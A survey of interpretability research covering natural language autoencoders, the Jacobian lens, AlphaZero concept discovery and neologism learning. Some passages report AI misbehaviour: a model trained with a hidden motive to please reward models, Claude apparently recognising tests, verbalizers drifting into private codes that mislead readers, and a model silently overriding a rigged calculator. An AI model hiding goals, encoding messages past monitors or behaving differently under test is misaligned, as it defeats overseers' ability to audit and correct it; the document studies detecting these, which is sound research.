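In May 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method that describes a whole representation without first dividing it into features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies the method to large language models. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a list of numbers for each token at each layer. The researchers call each list an activation.

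A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive the numbers for a word. A fixed prompt asks it to describe the activation, and it writes four or five short snippets of text. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those snippets and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the following as small as possible:

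average of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length one, z is the verbalizer's text, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output.

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8) and the verbalizer writes two descriptions. The reconstructor turns "a rhyme about a rabbit" into (0.8, 0.6), an error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. It turns "a recipe for carrot soup" into (1, 0), an error of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first. The reconstructor also learns to bring its output for each text closer to h, while the model under study doesn't change.

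Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure quality by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation).

A perfect NLA would score 1, and one that always guessed the mean would score 0. The NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why accurate rebuilding is not enough

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. If the verbalizer swapped "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything it wrote and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction would be the same as before, but the text would mislead anyone who read it. More generally, the error does not change if the verbalizer applies any reversible rewriting π to its text and the reconstructor undoes it.

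Two parts of the training keep the text in ordinary English. First, both copies learn from summaries before reinforcement learning begins. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce each of these summaries from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This step alone brought the variance explained to 0.3 or 0.4. Second, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the wording it learned in the first step.

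In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. But the summaries are one model's guesses about the processing inside another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

The published NLAs do not seem to rely much on a private code. Paraphrasing their text, reordering it or translating it into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. But Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, shows that such codes can develop. Dingeto trained small NLAs on texts made by filling in a template, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. This dependence mostly disappeared when a separately trained reconstructor was given the same text.

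A more common problem is that a false detail can have no effect on the reconstructor's output, so training doesn't discourage it. Dingeto changed specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction detectably worse. This is a lower bound, because the test also missed many details it should have detected. But reconstruction still worked when he paraphrased the explanations and got much worse when he masked their content words, so it seems to depend mainly on the gist.

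Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern using an NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. The judge picked the right description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. Denamganaï also assumed that the NLA's original descriptions were true, which they often aren't. The result is therefore only rough evidence of how well the reconstructor detects errors.

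Šekrst and Geld conclude that rebuilding an activation from a text shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. Similarly, a number plate identifies a car without describing its engine.

### What the descriptions got right and wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model had just read. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although the reconstructions improved. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that appeared once, and claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. The researchers therefore advise reading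 the descriptions for themes.

They also tested whether editing a description could change what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit, and the model normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor. If Δ is the difference between the two outputs, they replaced the model's activation h with

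h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the size of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

In the rhyme experiment, the edited text already contained the word the researchers hoped to see. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld add that the edit may act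 like a new instruction that penalises even numbers. If so, the result would show that the activation influences the choice, but not that it contains a belief about rewards.

The most convincing success involved a fault whose cause the researchers could check in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's text mentioned the language well before the model used it, often before anything in the prompt hinted at it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

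Claims about what a model suspects are much harder to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems from one coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. The evidence shows that something inside the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but it doesn't establish whether "it suspects a test" is the right description.

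### Tests with known answers

In one test, Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive. It did whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. An automated auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data discovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them.

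*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a wider set of tests on Qwen3-8B, another open model. Mossing also worked on the original NLA study, so the tests are not fully independent. In one group of tests, Qwen had to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. This suggests that the activations contained information that Qwen did not use when asked directly. However, the verbalizer is also a trained language model and may have added its own inferences. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone.

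In another test, a judge tried to determine from the NLA's description whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. If it answered the last question incorrectly, the researchers removed the mark and asked again. A change of answer showed that the hint had mattered.

Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and better versions of the NLA did not help. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related result by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This seriously limits how well NLAs can explain behaviour. Saying that a model "chose B because of the hint" implies that it would have answered differently without the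 hint, and one activation may contain little information about that.

More training made some descriptions less useful. Their scores for identifying a book's period and for revealing the method behind a mathematical answer rose at first and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaced this information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

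### Attempts to make the text more truthful

The simplest remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model judge the claims against the original text during a final 50 rounds of training, which made the claims substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The judge can also check only claims that the text confirms or contradicts, so the reward doesn't directly test claims about the model's own reasoning.

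*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces Flow-NLA, an NLA that models the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of making a single best guess. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and +1 equally often, while another fits activations that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best single guess is 0 for both, with an average squared error of 1, so ordinary training can't reward the verbalizer for telling them apart. In tests on three families of models, Flow-NLA limited the growth of false claims and writing defects while keeping the descriptions about as useful.

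Dingeto instead trains the model under study so that simple linear classifiers can read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial texts, new NLAs then described those facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. On a small pretrained language model, the NLA's claims about the chosen content were true less than half the time. However, a separate classifier, used to tell true claims from false ones, scored a random true claim above a random false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without Dingeto's training. The method requires someone to choose the facts in advance, much as a concept bottleneck requires a list of concepts.

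### What a language model can put into words

An NLA needs a separate model to describe the activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which representations a language model can already put into words by itself. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For layer ℓ, they compute

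J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at token t affects the final layer at token t′, which is either t or a later token. Averaging over a thousand prompts picks out effects that do not depend on a particular context. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score to every word in the model's vocabulary.

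For example, the researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Typically only about 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the representation formed by these active directions the J-space. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it has a large effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split the representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, with 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping in another concept's J-space part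 put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder.

Other abilities depend much less on the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, the model could name the language, give a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. Replacing the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the answers to the first two tasks, but the continuation stayed in Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right width without any number words appearing in the J-space. When the model was asked for the line's length, number words did appear, and changing them changed the answer.

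A model's answer about its own behaviour may therefore come from a different computation than the one that produced the behaviour. If someone asks the model why it broke a line after 46 characters, its answer may include the right count, even though the J-space count behind that answer played no part in placing the break.

A representation that the model can't report may still be easy for people to describe. For example, researchers can study the model from outside and find a feature for "the number of characters in this line". Gurnee and colleagues found that SAE features outside the J-space mostly concern low-level matters such as syntax. A hidden trigger for bad behaviour that the model can't put into words would be more worrying. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether an NLA would detect one, although methods that don't rely on verbal reports might.

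The lens probably underestimates what models can report, because it has directions only for single tokens. It splits "prompt injection" (instructions hidden in a text to manipulate a model) into two words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. Some of its lists make no sense to people, and it finds little in the first third of the layers.

### Cost and ways of failing

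Researchers can also question an activation using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions such as "What language is this text in?" from an activation. This method is convenient when researchers know what to look for, but the question can suggest an answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question shifted scores by about 10%, and the oracles sometimes invented confident answers.

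| Method | What it describes | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | One unit, using a fixed list | People mark concepts in many pictures | The right concept is missing from the list |
| Automatic labels | One unit or SAE feature, in a phrase | A model labels and tests each feature | The label fits only the strongest examples, or something correlated |
| NLA | One activation, in several snippets | Training two model copies, then about 500 tokens per activation | False details |
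| Activation oracle | One activation, in answer to a question | Training on questions with known answers | An invented answer that fits the question |
| Jacobian lens | One activation, as a ranked list of words | One matrix per layer, then a multiplication | Concepts with no single-token name |

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Reinforcement learning for one mid-sized NLA took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and reading every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA also works on lightly retrained versions of its model with little loss, so researchers don't need to train a new one for each version.

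Bazzani and Mossing reduced the work of reading activations by averaging them across neighbouring tokens. Averaging helped reveal when Qwen had made up a fact, because the signs were spread across the invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the signs of that word were concentrated at the start of the model's reply.

An NLA's text is probably most useful for suggesting what to test, since it is easy to read but hard to trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the calculator. The researchers then traced how individual features contributed to the output and found that the model had computed an answer ending in 91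 while reading the problem and gave it more weight than the calculator's result.

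## Teaching people concepts they have no word for

The explanations so far all use words that people already have. A concept bottleneck takes its names from a list, and a language model describing an activation has to use ordinary English. But a system may rely on a useful distinction that people have no word for. VGG-16's dimension for animals, cages and mesh is one example, though hardly anyone would gain much by learning it.

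People have more to learn from a system that does something better than they do. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it. If the move was good because of a general pattern AlphaGo had learned, nobody has a name for it yet.

### Do we need new words?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that we should coin new words (neologisms) for such concepts. They assume that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently, and they expect differences even where the two seem to share a concept.

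An ordinary word can hide the difference between a model's concept and a human one. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept something like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it only overlaps with what people mean by sentiment. A label like "string-M" might have made people more careful about the VGG-16 dimension that looked like "string" but also responded to other things.

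They also think words settle at a useful level of detail. No language has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one particular table, because nobody would use it twice. "Thing" applies to everything, so it conveys little information. Similarly, a complete record of a network's arithmetic is too detailed, and a test of only its outputs is too general. Words also combine, so someone who knows "house" and "boat" can make sense of "houseboat".

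Hewitt and colleagues mostly concede the obvious objection that a longer description in existing words would do. But they argue that long descriptions are cumbersome, and ask us to imagine describing a house every time we wanted to mention one. This makes a good case that new words are convenient, but the claim in their title is stronger. They also accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. A word saves time only after someone has learned the concept from a description or examples.

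Systems that surpass people will probably have found things that people have not, so the gap between human and machine concepts is likely to widen as models improve rather than close by itself.

The objection about longer descriptions is harder to defend when the best available description is true but too vague to use, as sometimes happens in chess.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero's choices

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath and colleagues still found that its network encodes concepts human players use, such as king safety. They mostly looked for concepts that people could already name, and they examined single positions instead of sequences of moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero to look for concepts that human players lack.

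They needed a way to find a concept vector without labelled examples, since nobody can label a concept they don't know. AlphaZero's own choices provided the contrast. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and settles on the line of play it rates best. Schut and colleagues assumed that it prefers this line to a rejected one because of some concept, and looked for a direction v along which the preferred line scores higher at every step:

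minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's representations of the positions after t steps of the preferred and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it keeps most entries at zero. (Read literally, v = 0 satisfies the condition, so in practice the inequality needs a margin.)

Suppose each representation has two numbers. The preferred line passes through (3, 1) and (4, 2), and the rejected line through (1, 1) and (2, 3). If the preferred line must score at least 1 higher at each step, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0), which gives the second number no weight. A real search provides many such comparisons, because AlphaZero also rejects alternatives at later points in the line. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

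The researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Choosing a move in these positions probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training. The method also worked on concepts with known labels, such as the presence of particular pieces, for which the inequality held in about 99% of comparisons on new positions.

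### Which concepts can be taught, and which are new?

Many of the resulting vectors represented a single position or something players already knew. Schut and colleagues first removed the vectors they could not teach to another network, which eliminated 97.6% of them. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the examples and tested it on the rest.

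Any good training might improve a weaker player, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the concept's test positions. The students trained on examples of the concept needed 50 passes through a small set to reach a level that would have taken at least 10,000 rounds of self-play.

The next filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and as many from strong human games, through AlphaZero's network. The positions themselves were about equally varied. But at the layer used for most of the study, AlphaZero's games produced representations with 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. They then checked how well k directions from each set could reproduce a concept vector v:

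novelty = ‖v − best fit from human games‖² − ‖v − best fit from AlphaZero's games‖².

For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8), with one direction from each set, (1, 0) from human games and (0, 1) from AlphaZero's. The human direction leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64 and AlphaZero's leaves 0.6² = 0.36, so the novelty is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. They kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed a further 27.1% of the concepts.

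The score is fairly weak evidence that a concept is new to people. It compares how AlphaZero's network responds to the two sets of games, and a grandmaster may know an idea that she rarely gets to play. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's own lines of play, so they may fit its games better whether or not people know the concept.

### Four grandmasters

The human test used puzzles instead of words. For each concept, a grandmaster first chose a move in four example positions, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations. Finally, the grandmaster chose moves in four new positions for the same concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

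The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, and each saw three or four concepts. The scores are anonymous. The puzzle counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and the total number of puzzles each player saw.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, of 12 |
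| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, of 16 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

One of the concepts combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In the first example, White has to develop a bishop. The grandmaster makes the natural move, straight to the square e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further up the board to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn move has weakened the cover around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses if Black's pawn is still on its original square.

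In another example, AlphaZero prepares to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which players normally avoid. It first makes a quiet queen move that stops a black knight from reaching a good square. The grandmaster called part of this plan "not natural".

This player found none of AlphaZero's four moves for the concept beforehand, but two of four in the new positions. In one, the player moved a bishop to force a black rook into passive defence before starting play on the other side of the board. In the other, a bishop move stopped White from advancing a pawn.

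The objection about longer descriptions also leaves out the role of examples, as this concept shows. "Improve your pieces while restricting your opponent's" uses only familiar words, but every grandmaster already knows this general advice and can't tell from it when to provoke a pawn move. Whatever the player learned came from the examples. A new word might be a convenient label afterwards, but the examples would still have been needed.

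Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but not all the ideas behind it, and then missed the move in a later puzzle. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player did not learn this concept. They say this may be because people give more weight to bringing the king to safety, and that the concept may need more examples.

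### How much did they learn?

All four players improved, but this would happen by chance one time in sixteen if the lessons made no difference and ties were impossible. The fourth player improved by a single puzzle. Since the last phase used new positions, nobody could improve by remembering answers. But the researchers acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and an easier final set would also raise scores.

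The grandmasters' only baseline was their own performance in the first phase. They had no comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as there was for the student networks. A player who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may learn that it often plays for space and makes quiet preparatory moves, which would help with the next dozen puzzles whatever concept they illustrate. The player would still have learned from AlphaZero, but not necessarily the particular concept behind a vector. A study could separate these two kinds of learning by giving some players examples of one concept and testing them on another.

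Familiarity with AlphaZero may also have mattered. Kramnik co-wrote the earlier study of human concepts in AlphaZero, so at least one participant already knew the program's play well.

However, the scores may understate what the players learned. In the last phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played a different one, which counted as wrong. They also had only four examples of each concept and limited time, and couldn't ask AlphaZero why it rejected their own moves.

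The study is therefore good evidence that very strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's examples within a few sessions. It provides much weaker evidence about which concepts they learned, and little evidence about ordinary players. Hewitt and colleagues think it matters that the grandmasters were close enough to AlphaZero's level to learn from it. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what they can do with help but not yet alone.

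### A new word in a language model

Researchers can make a new word for a language model and use it in a sentence straight away. A language model first looks up each token in a table of embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Neologism learning adds one entry to this table and trains only that entry, so the model behaves exactly as before if nobody uses the new word.

In a small trial, Hewitt and colleagues used this method to find out what Google's Gemma model treats as a good answer. Gemma rated several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the new word to make Gemma produce the kind it rated highly. When they requested a tiramisu recipe and asked for an answer that was extremely "not" this word, Gemma refused. Refusals were often the answers it had rated lowest, so the researchers learned something about Gemma's standard from the new word, although the ratings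 differed only modestly (3.8 out of 5 for extremely good answers and 3.2 for the opposite).

A fuller test followed that October. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained separate words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and single-sentence answers. Each used 2,100 training examples. A prompt asked a question and added "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. It came with one answer that showed the concept, y⁺, and one ordinary answer, y⁻. Let r(y) be the change in the log-probability of answer y since the start of training. The loss is

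−log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − log σ(βr(y⁺)),

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and β is a positive constant. The first term rewards the model for favouring y⁺ over y⁻, and the second for making y⁺ more likely in absolute terms. At the start both changes are zero, so the loss is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. With β = 0.2, it falls to about 0.44 once r(y⁺) is 5 and r(y⁻) is −5.

The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant. They asked for synonyms, and they also asked it twelve open questions and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into an instruction. To check a synonym or instruction, they put it into a prompt in place of the new word and looked at whether Gemma behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

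The table shows how far each method moved Gemma from its usual behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
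| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The long descriptions worked surprisingly well, since the model was given only examples of each behaviour, not definitions. This again supports the objection that existing words are enough. The main exception is the word for frequent use of "like". Its description mentions that habit, but Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini simply inferred it from how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies.

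A description can also pass the test without being accurate. The training examples for wrong answers were meant to be factually wrong or fatally flawed, but the description called for replies like a randomly chosen word or a string of random characters. It still scored 127%. Such replies are certainly wrong, but the description would give a reader a poor idea of what the new word had come to mean.

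### Why "lack" means "short"

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word trained to produce single-sentence answers and were surprised by one of them, "lack". The response also included a made-up claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". But when they followed questions with "Give me a lack answer", the average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. One response gave a tiramisu recipe as "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

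The effect carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people would see as unrelated but that affects the model similarly. Gemma also produced "record" as a synonym, but asking for a "record answer" did not change the length.

The researchers used their own judgment to decide which synonyms would seem odd to people. A person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that it should leave things out, so the synonyms would be worth testing on readers. Gemma and Gemini also come from the same company, so their shared reaction may reflect similar training more than anything about machines in general.

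Some of the other synonyms probably come from the existing words that the new words were copied from at the start of training. The new word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma later gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate" as its synonyms. The one for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma gave "solitary", "lone" and "single". Plug-in evaluation helps rule out the second set of synonyms, which had almost no effect. It is less helpful with the first set, because asking for an "accurate answer" shortened Gemma's replies from 787 words to 597.

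### When a new word is worth the trouble

All seven concepts have simple names in English, and Hewitt and colleagues produced the training examples by asking a model for them in plain words. They also tested a harder concept that no ordinary word covers, an answer that is more probable under a stronger model, Gemini, than a reference answer is. A new word for this concept succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt containing five examples. When the answers also had to be short and full of numbers, the combined scores were 0.48 with the new word and 0.39 with the examples.

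For the concept of short answers alone, though, the examples did better, by 92% to 74%. Examples also work better with stronger models. In a separate test of five of the simple concepts, ten examples in the prompt moved Gemma an average of 46% of the way to the target behaviour, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 96%.

Instead of teaching a model a new word, researchers could retrain the model. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry compared the two approaches in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (December 2025), using Mistral 7B, a small open model. They trained one word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to young schoolchildren. For fine-tuning, they used LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable matrices to a fixed model. LoRA trained about 3.4 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for a new word.

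| Method | Average length (words) | Suitability for children (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 303 | 3.0 |
| New word | 53 | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 346 | 5.7 |
| Plain instruction | 55 | 6.9 |
| Both new words together | 82 | 4.1 |

The new words beat fine-tuning on both concepts, but Park and colleagues had used the same settings for both methods and hadn't looked for the best ones for fine-tuning. Some fine-tuned answers repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, which raised the average length, though the median was 76 words. A plain instruction did as well as the new word on length and better on suitability for children. So when people can already describe a concept, it's usually easier to describe it than to teach a new word. The two new words also combined poorly in this experiment, although one supposed advantage of words is that they combine easily.

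When asked to describe answers for children, the model sometimes made up words, such as "poornessily", which it said meant making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that the model was trying to repeat the trained word, not inventing a vocabulary, and failed because it had hardly ever seen that word in an answer.

In all these experiments, the learner was a language model, so they don't show whether a person who reads a description of a new word, or sees answers produced with it, can then recognise the concept in new cases. The AlphaZero study did test this on people, but without using words.

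### When the user's vocabulary is too small

A system that explains itself in a user's own terms needs a way to detect when those terms are insufficient. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that explains plans and has this ability. In one example, from a modified version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a character has to reach a key. The system's plan is for the character to climb down, jump over a skull and go on to the key. The user asks why the character doesn't just walk left.

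The system can determine by simulation that walking into the skull fails, but the user can't understand the system's internal representation of the game. So the user first lists concepts that seem relevant, such as "on a ladder" or "holding the key". For each concept, the user gives examples of where it does and doesn't apply, and the system trains a classifier to recognise it.

To explain the failure, the system looks for a concept that walking left requires and that is absent beside the skull. It begins with every listed concept that is absent there. Then it takes random walks through nearby situations. Whenever walking left succeeds, it crosses out any candidate that is absent at that moment, because an action can't require something it has just succeeded without. If H is the set of remaining candidates and C(s) is the set of concepts present in situation s, each success changes H to

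H ∩ C(s).

Suppose the candidates are "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". The character walks left on open floor without the key, which rules out the last two, so the system gives "no skull on the left" as the reason. If the user had never listed a concept about the skull, no candidates would remain, and the system would report that the list of concepts is incomplete.

The system handles costs in a similar way. In the modified game, the character can attack the skull, but the attack has a cost of at least 500, compared with 20 for the whole original plan. The system searches for a small set of listed concepts that guarantees a high enough cost. Without a concept for the skull, it can establish only that attacking has a low cost in some situations that fit the user's terms, so it can't show that the user's plan is worse. This too is a sign that a concept is missing.

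A later book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), applies the same idea to a system that has learned a full set of rules in the user's terms. If the user proposes a worse plan and those rules can't exclude it, the vocabulary is too small.

The check can miss a gap in the vocabulary. If walking left happens to succeed only on the top platform during the random walks, "on the top platform" will remain in H as a false explanation, so H won't be empty. More samples make this less likely. Sreedharan and colleagues also have the system estimate its confidence in an explanation and withhold it if that confidence is below a threshold.

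It can also report a gap when a longer description would be enough. Suppose a door opens for anyone who has a key or a password. Some people get in without the key and others without the password, so the system rules out both concepts. It lacks only the combination "has a key or a password", which the user could easily express in existing words.

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) proposes that once the system has found a gap, it ask the user for the missing concept and give a hint, such as highlighting the relevant part of the screen. A user who sees the skull highlighted would probably think of the concept at once, and could then supply examples for a new classifier.

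This works if the user knows the concept and forgot to list it. But a system that outperforms people may need a concept that its user has never had, and the set H is empty in both cases. When the user lacks the concept, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs that teach students individually. They present this as a research challenge and did not test it. One possible method is to use puzzles, as was done with the grandmasters. The system would choose examples of the missing concept and check whether the user can apply it to new ones.

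## Whether people understand the features they are shown

The grandmasters had to apply AlphaZero's concepts to new chess positions, which is a better test of understanding than asking whether the lessons made sense. Researchers can test image features similarly, by showing people what a feature responds to and asking them to predict something about a new picture. Other experiments test whether explanations help people predict a model's answers, notice its mistakes or make better decisions.

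### Choosing between two pictures

In the usual forced-choice test, a participant sees nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. She then sees two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and picks the one she thinks activates it more strongly. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used this test on GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. They asked whether synthetic pictures, which a program optimises to activate a unit as strongly as possible, explain the unit better than ordinary photographs. Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic pictures. With no examples, they were close to chance. In a second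 experiment with 23 people, those who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The largest network had 13 times as many weights as GoogLeNet, and some had learned from 400 million pictures instead of about one million. People scored about 80% on all nine networks when the examples were photographs, and no network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Networks that classified more accurately, or made more human-like decisions, were no easier either. There had been some reason to expect larger networks to be easier to understand, since they have more room to give each feature its own unit.

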